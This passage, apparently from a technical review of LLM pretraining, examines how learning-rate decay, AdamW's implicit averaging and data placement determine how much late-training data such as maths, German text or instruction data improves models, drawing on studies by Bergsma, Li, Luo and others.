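The English score rose in the last step even though the share of English text had fallen. Trillion Labs attributes this to transfer between languages and the additional maths and code. It cites *Does Your Data Spark Joy?* (Blakeney, Paul and colleagues, 2024), an early study that reported gains from giving particular domains more weight at the end of training.

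There is a further difficulty in dividing up the gain. Let $M(r,d)$ be the score with learning rate $r$ (high or falling) and data $d$ (old or new). Then

$$\begin{aligned}M(\text{falling},\text{new})-M(\text{high},\text{old})=\;&[M(\text{falling},\text{old})-M(\text{high},\text{old})]\\&+[M(\text{high},\text{new})-M(\text{high},\text{old})]\\&+\text{interaction}\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the effect of the falling rate alone, and the second is that of the new data alone. The interaction is the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Trillion Labs didn't train a version on the new data at the high rate, so the 4.75 points that seem to come from the data are the second bracket plus the interaction. Without the decay, the new data might have helped just as much, or it might have done very little.

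### The same late data under two schedules

Li and colleagues tested whether the effect of adding curated text late in training depends on the learning-rate schedule. They trained models with a cosine schedule and with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, each with and without a higher proportion of curated text (such as books, encyclopedias and academic papers) in the last 10% of training. Under the warmup-stable-decay schedule, the extra curated text raised the average score over six benchmarks to 38.10, the highest of the four combinations. Under the cosine schedule, it slightly lowered the average.

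The choice of learning rate schedule alone seems to make little difference. In a separate comparison with no change of data, cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules reached nearly the same final loss and similar benchmark scores.

In both runs with more curated text, the change came in the last tenth of training, but it helped in one and slightly hurt in the other, so placing such data late is not enough to make it useful. The two runs differed in the learning rate during that period. In the team's schedule comparison, the rate started at 0.001 and ended at 0.0001. With the cosine schedule, it has already fallen to 12% of its peak when the last tenth begins, and it ends at 10%. With warmup-stable-decay, it is still at its peak at the start of the last tenth. If the runs with curated text used the same rates, and the decay was linear, the average learning rate over the last tenth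 was about five times as high with warmup-stable-decay.

Li and colleagues conjecture that the model needs time to adapt to a new data mix, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. They say this needs further experiments. The harm under the cosine schedule was also small enough that it might not recur in a second run.

French-English models from the research institute Inria fit the same pattern. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model on 3.5 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate to 0.00003 by the end. They held it there for another 500 billion tokens while adding the training sets of popular benchmarks and, in the last 100 billion tokens, raising the share of instruction-like data to about 20%. The average benchmark score rose only from 66.9 to 67.1. They trained a 24B model on the same final mix while lowering its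 learning rate to zero, and its average score rose from 64.3 to 65.9 over the last 200 billion tokens. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to confirm the conjecture, but the 8B result is another case in which late, targeted data had very little effect at a low learning rate.

The falling rate has a clearer effect on loss. The *Marin 8B Retrospective* describes how the Marin project lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak over 1.34 trillion tokens, then trained at that final rate for about 300 billion more with otherwise the same settings. Once the rate stopped falling, the loss declined much more slowly. These tokens were the last in the run, so if late position had been driving the improvement, the loss should have kept falling as quickly.

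Much of the drop in loss may also be temporary. Earlier in the same project, the team annealed the model, then raised the learning rate again and switched to a new web corpus. The training loss went back up and settled only slightly below its pre-anneal level. The two levels are hard to compare because the corpus changed, but the pattern fits Wen's river-valley picture.

### Changing only the data

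Other experiments compare data mixes under the same schedule. Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) describe KletterMix, a German corpus of 725 billion tokens machine-translated from the English corpus ClimbMix. They pretrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on FineWeb2-DE, a collection of German web text, then annealed copies of it on either KletterMix or GermanWeb, another German collection. They also trained a model on KletterMix from the start. In the table, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions.

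| Training data | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2-DE | 28.7 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 23.0 | 38.3 |
| FineWeb2-DE, then GermanWeb | 30.0 | 65.0 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 37.6 |
| FineWeb2-DE, then KletterMix | 29.0 | 69.0 | 34.2 | 25.2 | 39.4 |
| KletterMix throughout | 29.0 | 65.0 | 34.4 | 26.5 | 38.7 |

Annealing on KletterMix gave an average score 1.8 points higher than annealing on GermanWeb, but each average has a standard error of about 1.4, partly because the PIQA test had only 100 questions. The two anneals clearly differ only on the HellaSwag benchmark, by 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.5 on each score.

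On HellaSwag, the model that received KletterMix only at the end did almost as well as the model trained on it throughout. This doesn't show that late tokens count for more, because the same result would occur if the first portion of KletterMix produced most of the improvement wherever it came in training, as in the invented maths run.

The second experiment measures per-token influence better. Kraus and colleagues took the 7B Olmo 3 model after its first pretraining stage and annealed it in five separate runs, each on about 12 billion tokens with the same learning-rate schedule. They varied only the share of KletterMix and filled the rest of the mix with ClimbMix. The German score is an average over four benchmarks.

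| Share of KletterMix | KletterMix tokens | German score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 45.4 |
| 5% | 0.6 billion | 47.9 |
| 10% | 1.2 billion | 48.5 |
| 15% | 1.8 billion | 48.9 |
| 20% | 2.4 billion | 49.9 |

Every run had the same learning rate schedule, so the falling rate can't explain these differences. The first 0.6 billion tokens of German added 2.5 points, or about 4.2 per billion. The next 1.8 billion added 2.0 points, or 1.1 per billion. The average score on the English versions of the benchmarks was 66.3 with no KletterMix and 66.6 with 20%, so replacing some of the English text didn't visibly lower English performance. KletterMix is a translation of ClimbMix, so the control is unusually good, although the team used only the documents with the highest estimated translation quality. They ran each mix once.

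In Marin's short annealing runs, higher-quality text did not always raise benchmark scores. The control run annealed on the ordinary pretraining mix. When the team replaced 30% of this mix with sources such as scientific papers or Wikipedia, loss improved on similar text, but benchmark scores were lower than the control's. Scores beat the control's only when half of that 30% was FLAN, the instruction data also used in OLMo 2. Using FLAN for the whole 30% gave lower scores than the control. The team's explanation is that the wider web contains more multiple-choice questions and similar material than papers and encyclopedias do, so the replacement removed useful practice.

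The same tokens can therefore influence one measure positively and another negatively. This also makes the Trillion 7B result harder to interpret, because "quality" there means whatever the filter selects for.

In another set of runs, Marin changed the data while holding the learning rate at a tenth of its peak. Adding OLMo 2's synthetic maths raised GSM8K from 50.9 to 61.1 and MATH from 18.4 to 21.1. Adding FLAN barely changed MMLU (65.1 compared with 65.3). Marin had no matching run on the old mix, but the maths gain agrees with the LLM-jp experiments, where the new data also helped without a falling rate. In OLMo 2, a falling rate on the old mix improved multiple-choice scores but not GSM8K. The maths gains seem to come mainly from the data, while the falling rate does more for general benchmarks and loss.

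Changing the mix may also disturb a model, regardless of which mix is better. *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, a plan for a later Marin experiment, identifies this as a gap in the team's earlier tests. The team planned to compare anneals on four mixes: the original; Nemotron-CC, a newer web corpus, with code; the second mix plus Dolmino; and the third mix plus further sources. They would measure loss on general text, loss on instruction data and MMLU. For its final anneal, Marin used a mix of the fourth kind, with 70% Nemotron-CC and 30% from sources the team considered high-quality.

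### Whether late data teaches the test

Other late data raises the same doubts as OLMo 2's maths data, because it may teach the model the format of the test or include the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) call the first "training on the test task". It isn't improper and doesn't require any test questions to leak, but it can make one model look more capable than another when the first has only had more training on that kind of task.

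Li and colleagues measured the effect of including instruction data in the decay phase. They ran two 50,000-step decays from the same checkpoint, both on natural text with a high proportion of curated sources. The only difference was that the second mix included 7% instruction data. CMMLU is another Chinese exam benchmark, and ARC-Easy is the easier half of ARC.

| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
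|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| CMMLU | 42.35 | 49.79 |
| C-Eval | 43.61 | 52.41 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 |

If the batch size was 4 million tokens, as in the main run, the instruction data came to about 14 billion tokens and added roughly half a point of MMLU per billion. That is close to Ai2's figure for its Reddit-based multiple-choice questions.

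The scoring method may partly explain the suspiciously large gains on ARC. The team scored ARC in two ways, by the probability the model gave to the text of each option and by the probability it gave to each option's letter, and reported the higher result. A model that has learned to answer with a letter can score higher by the second method without having learned any more science.

The effect is large enough to change how good a model appears. Bilibili released one model trained with late instruction data and one without. The model with that data averages 64.9 on six benchmarks, well above Llama 2 13B at 57.5. The model without it averages 50.6, about the same as Llama 2 7B.

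A fair test of the format explanation would give both models the same practice in following instructions before comparing them. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) did something like this for MiniCPM, a family of small models that popularised the warmup-stable-decay schedule. According to Kumaresan and colleagues, adding instruction data in the decay stage improved MiniCPM's results even after the same fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning provides that practice, the model probably learned more from the late data than the form of an answer, or learned that form more effectively.

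Practice with the format also can't replace knowledge. The Agaram base model was trained on plenty of instruction data during its learning-rate decay, but it scores close to chance on knowledge benchmarks. One of the chat models built from it chose option C for about 72% of multiple-choice questions. Kumaresan and colleagues briefly fine-tuned that model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. Its accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of a control, and it chose C as often as before. Agaram had trained on only 50 billion tokens, compared with 2.8 trillion for Bilibili's model. Late instruction data may help mostly when a model has already learned many of the answers but can't yet give them in the form the test requires.

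Leakage is a separate problem, which Godey and colleagues studied by causing it deliberately. They first trained their 8B model on a mix with benchmark training sets, then on 100 billion tokens of a mix with the test sets. The scores below are from tests without worked examples in the prompt. The last column is CareQA, a multiple-choice healthcare benchmark that they left out of the leaked data. Its scores come from the versions with 8%, 16% and 50% leaked data.

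| 8B model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CareQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without test sets | 43.4 | 41.8 | 39.4 |
| With test sets | 62.1 | 71.9 | 54.8 to 56.3 |

The rise on CareQA can't come from memorised answers to its questions. The model may have become better at multiple choice generally or learned medical knowledge from the leaked exams. Three other held-out benchmarks changed by 4 points or less.

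The team needed a mix with 16% test data to reach the average score of Qwen2-7B, a strong model of similar size. At the higher proportions, the model went through the test sets several hundred times and still didn't answer every question correctly. When test data made up more than 75% of the mix, the model memorised it, and small changes in prompt wording could make its scores collapse. Accidental leaks are normally much rarer than in these mixes, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gain from an annealing phase.

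Leaked benchmark questions could still explain some of the gain, especially where developers filter for quality. Godey and colleagues found that quality filters tend to rate these questions very highly. A team that replaces ordinary web text with the top 10% or 20% of documents may therefore increase the share of leaked questions without intending to. This could account for part of Trillion Labs' gain from filtering. Marin gives a similar warning about all its benchmark results, because test questions appear in several of the public collections it used, including Dolmino.

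Format can still distort results when researchers measure loss on held-out text instead of benchmark scores. When Marin doubled the length of its decays, the loss fell on most text resembling the training data but rose on collections from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The team found that many of these texts ended with a space, unlike the training data. After a longer decay, the model gave those final spaces an even lower probability, which raised the loss for a reason unrelated to how well it predicted the language.

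### The comparison none of these experiments makes

All these experiments can establish a phase gain, and the better-controlled ones can also show what caused it. They don't measure retention, and they can't establish a position effect, which requires comparing the influence of the same tokens early and late in training. The KletterMix experiment on the 7B model and Bilibili's 7% comparison both give good estimates of per-token influence late in training, but not early on. To estimate the early influence, Kraus and colleagues would have had to put the same 2.4 billion German tokens into an earlier part of Olmo 3's pretraining and then finish the run on English text alone, which would mean repeating much of the pretraining.

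The nearest thing to evidence about placing data earlier comes from the smallest Gaperon model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. Halfway through training, Godey and colleagues switched to a very similar mix that included less than 2% instruction-like data, without changing the learning rate. The average benchmark score immediately jumped almost to its final level. In the second half, they lowered the learning rate further and introduced better mixes with more instruction data, but the score barely improved. The model may have been too small to benefit, or the first small amount of instruction data may already have provided most of the possible gain. Either way, the largest gain from instruction data in that run came in the middle of training, at a constant learning rate.

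## How the optimizer weights early and late tokens

The learning rate may explain why late data helped in some of these runs and did nothing in others. An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights, and most developers of large language models use one called AdamW. Its update rule can be used to calculate how much of each training step's change to the weights remains in the finished model.

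### AdamW's weights as a moving average

At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight slightly towards zero (weight decay) and then moves it in the direction that recent gradients favour:

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength, usually 0.1 for language models. The term $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division removes most of the gradient's scale, so one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less.

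Xi Wang and Laurence Aitchison, in *How to Set AdamW's Weight Decay as You Scale Model and Dataset Size* (2024), noticed that this rule is a moving average in disguise. Define the update as $x_t=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$, and the rule becomes

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}+\eta_t\lambda\,x_t$$

The new weights are mostly the old weights, with a small share $\eta_t\lambda$ of the new update mixed in. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues worked out what this implies when the learning rate changes during training. After two steps, starting from weights $\theta_0$,

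$$\theta_2=(1-\eta_2\lambda)(1-\eta_1\lambda)\,\theta_0+(1-\eta_2\lambda)\,\eta_1\lambda\,x_1+\eta_2\lambda\,x_2$$

The second step has shrunk the first update by a factor of $1-\eta_2\lambda$. Every later step does the same to all the updates before it, so after $T$ steps the coefficient of update $i$ is

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

These coefficients and the one on the starting weights are all positive and add up to one, so the finished model is a weighted average of its starting point and every update, with $c_i$ as the weight of update $i$. The first factor of $c_i$, $\eta_i\lambda$, is the update's initial share of the average, and the second factor, the product, is the fraction of that share left at the end of training.

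At a constant learning rate, the averaging weight of an update falls to about 37% of its original value after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ further steps. Dividing this number of steps by the length of the run gives the AdamW timescale:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}=\frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

$B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, $D$ the number in the whole run, and $\eta$ the peak learning rate. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the average reaches back over roughly a tenth of the run at the peak learning rate. It covers a larger fraction of the run when batches are larger, and a smaller fraction when the learning rate is higher, weight decay is stronger or the run is longer.

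An update's averaging weight, $c_i$, doesn't capture its full influence on the final model. Removing an early batch would put the parameters on a different path and change every later gradient, and $c_i$ ignores those changes. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge this and use the average as a conceptual model because it helps predict what happens in real runs.

### A worked example

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 at the peak learning rate, and ignore the warmup. Let $r(s)$ be the learning rate, as a fraction of its peak, when a fraction $s$ of training is complete. A product of many factors just below one is close to an exponential, so the tokens from point $a$ to the end of the run carry a total averaging weight of

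$$W(a)=1-\exp\!\left(-\frac1\tau\int_a^1 r(s)\,ds\right)$$

For the last 10% of tokens, $a$ is 0.9, and the result depends heavily on the schedule:

- **Constant rate throughout.** The integral is 0.1, so the weight is $1-e^{-1}$, or 63%.
- **Constant rate, then a linear fall to zero over the last 10%.** The average rate over that stretch is half the peak, so the integral is 0.05 and the weight is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%.
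- **Linear fall to zero over the whole run.** The rate is already down to a tenth of its peak when the last 10% begins. The integral is only 0.005, and the weight is $1-e^{-0.05}$, or 5%.

A shorter timescale shifts the average towards the end. If $\tau$ is 0.02 and the rate falls linearly over the whole run, the last 10% of tokens carries $1-e^{-0.25}$, or 22%. The same formula gives the averaging weight of other parts of the run:

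| Learning rate | $\tau$ | First 70% of tokens | 70–80% | 80–90% | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 23% | 63% |
| Falls over the last 10% | 0.1 | 8% | 14% | 38% | 39% |
| Falls over the whole run | 0.1 | 64% | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Falls over the whole run | 0.02 | 11% | 26% | 41% | 22% |

With a timescale $\tau$ of 0.1, the last 10% of tokens receives about 60% of the total averaging weight if the learning rate is constant and about 5% if it falls linearly over the whole run, compared with 10% if all tokens were weighted equally. Later tokens keep more of their initial weight because fewer steps remain to shrink it, but a lower learning rate makes that initial weight smaller. Under the linear schedule, these effects balance and the averaging weight peaks when a fraction $\sqrt\tau$ of training remains. This is 68% of the way through the run for a timescale of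 0.1 and 86% for 0.02.

The average also helps explain why lowering the learning rate reduces the loss even when the data stays the same. In the constant-rate example, most of the finished model comes from the last tenth of the updates, including the noise in those batches. When the rate falls linearly over the whole run, no tenth contributes more than 19%, so more of the noise cancels out. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because in Bergsma and colleagues' tests, a warmup-stable-decay schedule beat a linear fall to a tenth of the peak even though it averaged over the updates less evenly. They suggest that a rate close to zero also helps by letting the model settle into a low point of the loss.

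### Predicting what a model retains

The averaging weights suggest that a finished model should do best on the batches with the highest $c_i$. Bergsma and colleagues tested this by running finished 610-million-parameter models over their own training batches in the original order. Models trained with a constant learning rate, or one that fell linearly to a tenth of its peak, had markedly lower loss on the very last batches. When the rate fell linearly to zero, loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end.

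The training re-evaluation curve makes this measurement systematic. If $\mathcal B_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ are the final weights, the curve is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{re}}(t)=\mathcal L(\mathcal B_t;\theta_T)$$

Bergsma and colleagues found that the averaging weights alone predict the curve's shape badly. With a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell, the weights had peaks throughout training, but the matching dips in the curve were faint for early batches and became clear only later. They therefore added a second factor:

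$$\hat{\mathcal L}_{\text{re}}(\hat t)=1-c(\hat t)^p\,\hat t^{\,m}$$

Here $\hat t$ is the fraction of training completed. The formula describes only the shape of the curve, on a scale where 1 means no retention. The exponent $p$ made little difference, so it was fixed at 0.5. The exponent $m$ sets how strongly the formula discounts early batches.

The second factor represents drift. An update moves the weights towards values that suit its batch, given where the weights are at the time. By the end of training, the weights are in a different region, where other values may suit the same batch better. The early update is still part of the average, but it no longer helps with the text that produced it and may hurt.

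Drift can move the lowest point of the curve a long way. With a linear fall to zero and a timescale of 0.1, the averaging weight peaks at 68% of training. An exponent $m$ of 1 would put the lowest point of the curve at about 79%, and an exponent of 10 at about 95%.

A comparison of two 3.9-billion-parameter models supports this account. Both trained with the same data, learning rate, batch size and weight decay, so they had the same averaging weights. One started from a random initialization and the other from a model already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The already trained model's curve closely followed its averaging weights, while the new model retained little except data from near the end of training, as expected if drift is large while a model is still learning the basics and small once it has settled.

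Bergsma and colleagues measured 578 of these curves. Runs with the same timescale had curves of almost the same shape, except at very large batch sizes, whether they changed the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. Using 111-million-parameter models, they fitted a formula that predicts $m$ from the timescale and the number of training tokens per parameter. It predicted the shapes for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters with a correlation of about 0.98, so a developer can estimate the curve before training a large model.

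The predictions are less informative about how much timing matters. The dip in the curve became shallower as the number of tokens per parameter increased. The placement experiments on the 610-million-parameter model used 82 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo 2 7B had trained on more than 500 by the time its annealing phase began. Placing data at the best position may therefore help less in models like OLMo 2, which train on far more text for their size.

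### Moving the same data through the run

The curve is useful for choosing where to put data only if text placed at its lowest point also improves performance on new text. In the 610-million-parameter test, the 5 billion tokens that Bergsma and colleagues moved through ten positions were 30% code from GitHub. Most of the rest came from the same kinds of web pages, books and papers as the ordinary mix, which had no GitHub code. They trained one model for each position under each of three learning-rate schedules, 30 in all, and measured the loss on held-out text from the code-rich mix. Their settings correspond to a timescale of about 0.1, the same as in the worked example:

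$$\tau=\frac{1.03\text{ million}}{0.002\times0.1\times50\text{ billion}}\approx0.10$$

One schedule kept the learning rate high for the first 70% of training and then cut it to a hundredth of its peak. The code was best placed before the cut. Under this schedule, the 10% of training tokens just before the cut carries about 61% of the averaging weight, while each 10% after it carries about 1%. The ordinary training loss fell quickly after the cut, so a developer who looked only at this loss would have placed the code there, where the model could learn least from it.

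When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the last tenth of training was the best place for the data and had the lowest average re-evaluation loss. This result doesn't follow from the averaging weights alone, since the last tenth carries only about 5% of the total weight, so drift must have reduced the value of earlier positions considerably. The re-evaluation loss curve turned upwards just before the end, which suggests that a slot slightly before the final steps would have been better still, but Bergsma and colleagues did not test positions that precisely. When the learning rate fell linearly to a tenth of its peak, the best position again matched the lowest part of the curve.

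In these runs, the same tokens helped more in some positions than in others. But even badly placed code helped, since all 30 models had a lower loss on the code-rich text than a model trained without it. Under each schedule, only the best of the ten positions beat spreading the same tokens evenly across the run. Concentrating data at a poorly chosen point may therefore work no better than spreading it evenly, and possibly worse.

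The loss on ordinary text was highest when the code was in the position that was best for code. Text seen at that point has a stronger effect on the final model, so replacing ordinary text with code there raises the loss on ordinary text more.

Bergsma and colleagues ran a second test on the 3.9-billion-parameter model after its learning rate had fallen to zero. They raised the rate again and trained on 18 billion more tokens while lowering it linearly back to zero. During this phase, they inserted 1.3 billion tokens of a mix with 28% mathematical web text instead of 2%. They placed this segment either about 60% of the way through (near the lowest point of the curve) or at the very end.

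The earlier placement gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical text at all three peak learning rates tested. The learning rate explains much of the difference. If the rate fell linearly from the start of the phase, the segment at the end received about 0.5% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the earlier segment received about 5%. The differences in loss were small, as expected, since the inserted text made up about 0.14% of the model's training data.

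In the smaller models trained from scratch, with a learning rate that fell linearly to zero, the special data worked best in the last tenth of the run. In this already pretrained model, with the same kind of schedule, the end was the worse of the two positions tested. One likely reason is that a pretrained model's weights drift less during further training, so earlier updates keep their value and the low learning rate at the end matters more. Advice about where to put data in a first training run may be wrong for continued pretraining.

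An additional run included the mathematical segment in the original pretraining at the predicted low point, about 97% of the way through. This worked as well as the best continued-pretraining run, without the extra training or the need to choose a new learning rate.

### The null result for Llama 3 405B

Bergsma and colleagues also use the averaging weights to explain why annealing on benchmark training problems helped Llama 3 8B but not the 405B model. Meta attributes the difference to the larger model's reasoning ability, but Bergsma and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate schedule. Meta lowered the 405B model's learning rate from 0.0000008 to zero over the final 40 million tokens, which took only about three steps.

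The model could hardly have learned anything from three steps at such a low rate. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so three steps could move it by about two millionths at most. A single step at the peak rate in the 610-million-parameter runs could move a weight several hundred times as far. If Meta had used this schedule for its test, the result would not show whether large models benefit from such data.

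But Meta used that schedule for the final anneal, and the null result came from a separate experiment with the benchmark training sets. The explanation works only if Meta also trained the 405B model for about three steps in that experiment, and Bergsma and colleagues offer no evidence that it did. Meta would have had little reason to test a dataset on a schedule too short for any dataset to help.

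Even for the final anneal, the calculation depends on the puzzling figure of 40 million tokens, which is only about three steps. If it is a misprint for 40 billion, the phase lasted about 2,500 steps, and the weights could have moved hundreds of times as far. That might well be enough for the model to learn something from the data.

If the published length of Meta's final anneal is right, the optimizer explanation is therefore a good reason to doubt that the anneal taught the model much. But it is a weak explanation for the benchmark result, and Meta's own explanation remains untested. Annealing the 405B model on the same problems for several hundred steps at a higher learning rate would help decide between the two explanations. A clear gain on MATH would favour the optimizer explanation, and no gain would count against it.

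### A different way to measure influence

Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of removing a single training example by computing its "data value embedding", a list of numbers that summarises how the example's update to the model carries through the rest of training. They compare this embedding with the gradient on a test example to estimate the training example's influence on that test example.

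Wang and colleagues' formula has the same two parts as the averaging weight, a learning rate and a product over later steps that reduces the effect. In the AdamW average, weight decay reduces the effect equally in every direction, whereas in their formula the curvature of the loss reduces it mostly in directions that later data also pushes on.

An early document's influence also depends on the text that follows it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, removing an early document about quantum computing makes little difference if many similar documents follow, because the model would have learned the same things from them. The early document keeps more of its influence if few similar ones follow. Rare kinds of documents might therefore lose less by coming early than ordinary web text does. The code experiment suggests that position still matters, though, since the rest of the training mix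 had no GitHub code and the code still worked better at some points in training than at others.

In the 410-million-parameter model, estimated influence was high at the start, low in the middle and rising towards the end. Wang and colleagues explain the early peak by gradients that were large at first and soon shrank, so later steps did less to weaken the effect of the first updates. The middle batches had ordinary gradients and many similar batches after them.

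Both methods therefore show a long period, from soon after the start until well into the run, in which a typical batch leaves little trace in the final model, and both show that later batches tend to leave more. The results differ for the first few percent of training, where Wang and colleagues estimate high influence and Bergsma and colleagues find almost no retention. The two results can both be right if the first batches set the course of the run, so that removing them changes the final model, even though that model does no better on their text than on text it has never seen.

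The disagreement about the very end of training comes partly from how Wang and colleagues present their scores. They divide each batch's influence by its learning rate, which removes the effect of the low learning rate that weakens tokens at the end of an anneal. The rising line therefore shows influence per unit of learning rate. Because their cosine schedule lowered the learning rate late in the run, the actual influence of the last batches would have risen less, and may have fallen. Dividing by the learning rate also inflates the early peak, which falls within the warmup, when the rate was still climbing from zero.

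Another reason for caution is that the method assumes plain gradient descent, while the language model was trained with AdamW. Wang and colleagues also compared the method's estimates with the results of actually removing examples only in small image-recognition networks, where they agreed well. The late rise disappeared when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 model on a sample of the Pile, a broad text collection. It did appear when they trained the same model for three passes over a small collection of Wikipedia articles, probably because the model was overfitting.

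Wang and colleagues also tested their result by training models on batches selected to resemble a validation set. Selecting batches only during the early peak, less than 4% of training, produced about half the improvement of selecting them throughout. This supports the importance of early data with evidence from trained models that doesn't depend on the influence estimates. Selecting batches in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 produced 96% of the improvement, which is less striking given the length of the second period. If 2,000 steps were less than 4% of training, the run had more than 50,000 steps, and over half of them came after step 20,000.

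### Retention and benefit

When the learning rate changes, better retention no longer predicts greater benefit. In the 3.9-billion-parameter test, the highest of the three learning rates produced the deepest dip in the re-evaluation curve, which means the model retained the text from that part of the run especially well. But that rate also produced the worst results on new mathematical text. Even with the better placement, the model predicted such text less well than it had before the extra training.

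The 610-million-parameter runs had a similar mismatch. When the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, putting the code in the last tenth of the run gave a lower loss on new code-rich text than many placements did when the rate fell to zero, even though the re-evaluation loss was higher. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the same low loss on old text either by memorising it or by learning patterns that also apply elsewhere. Their curve doesn't distinguish between the two.

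Forgetting can be useful. A developer could in principle design a learning-rate schedule that flattens the curve, so that the model retains all its training text equally well. But the rate would have to fall very rapidly, and such schedules have performed worse than gentler ones. Bergsma and colleagues also note that the best timescale becomes a smaller fraction of the run as models train on more tokens per parameter. A longer run therefore does better when a larger share of its early updates fades.

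Whether an example helps also depends on what the model has already learned. In the toy model from *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a network learned the features of various animals and plants. Early in training, when the network was learning to tell animals from plants, giving more weight to the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, giving more weight to the same example made it worse on sparrows. An update's averaging weight can't capture this change because it depends only on the learning rate and weight decay.

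For alignment documents, the re-evaluation curve could narrow down which positions in training are worth testing. It would show where a model is likely to retain the documents, but not how their placement affects its behavior in situations the documents don't describe. To find the best position, a team would still need to train models with the documents in different places and compare their misalignment rates.

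## Whether the very end is the best place for scarce data

The highest-rated part of FineMath, an open collection of mathematical web pages, contains about 10 billion tokens, while large pretraining runs use trillions. A developer with a fixed amount of compute who wants to use such a collection without repeating it must decide when to train on it and when to lower the learning rate. Many developers do both at the end of the run, so the model trains on its best text while its weights are changing least.

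Results from Bergsma and colleagues and from Li and colleagues already suggested that saving scarce data for the very end of pretraining can be a mistake, but neither team jointly varied when the data enters and when the learning rate decays.

### Sorting a whole corpus by quality

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) took late placement to its extreme by sorting an entire training set from worst to best. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus. A small classifier had scored each document by its resemblance to instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit. Every run used the same documents, ordered by ascending score, by descending score or at random.

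At a constant learning rate, ascending order led to a clearly lower validation loss than random order. Most of this advantage disappeared under a warmup-stable-decay schedule that ended at 1/300 of the peak rate, and it was smaller still under a cosine schedule. The team then varied the length of the decay, from none to 37% of training, and the final rate. The longer the decay or the lower the final rate, the less the model gained from sorting.

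Luo and colleagues explain this by splitting each gradient into a signal, which points towards steady improvement, and noise from the particular batch. A falling learning rate shrinks both. When all batches are alike, the reduction in noise is worth the weaker signal, but in a sorted run the weakened signal comes from the documents the developer saved for last.

The loss figures overstate the benefit of sorting. The validation set consisted of the 100,000 highest-scoring documents from a separate part of the corpus, and a model trained in ascending order of score finishes on the text most like them. As a separate check, the table gives the average score across eight benchmarks.

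| Learning rate | Random order | Ascending order |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The best result came from ascending order at a constant learning rate, but it leads the best conventional run by only 0.39 points. Differences this small depend on a handful of questions. Under warmup-stable-decay, for example, random order leads by 0.22 points because that model answered ten more of the 299 ARC-Challenge questions correctly. The sorted model is slightly ahead on average across the other seven benchmarks. Sorting also raised the score by 0.6 points under the cosine schedule, where it should have helped least judging by the loss curves.

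### Averaging checkpoints in place of decay

The last row of the table shows Luo and colleagues' proposed remedy, curriculum model averaging. They keep the learning rate constant so that late documents still change the weights, then average the final checkpoints to remove the noise.

Averaging has an effect on the weights similar to that of a falling rate. Let $M_0$ be the model at some late point in training and $g_j$ the total change to its weights between checkpoints $j-1$ and $j$. The plain average of the next $N$ checkpoints is

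$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_i=M_0+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{N-j+1}{N}\,g_j$$

Averaging six checkpoints counts the first change in the weights in full, the next at five sixths, and the last at only one sixth. Averaging therefore discounts the latest data, as lowering the learning rate does, but only over the stretch that the checkpoints cover. During the run, the weights still update at the full learning rate, so each new gradient reflects the full effect of the earlier documents. That isn't possible if the rate has already dropped.

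The team also tested a more realistic set-up with 29 billion tokens of lower-quality web text followed by 5 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. With both parts in random order and a normal learning-rate decay during the second, the average score was 47.49. Replacing the decay with a constant rate and averaging raised the score only to 47.71. With the constant rate and averaging, sorting only the second part gave 47.45, and sorting both parts gave 48.69.

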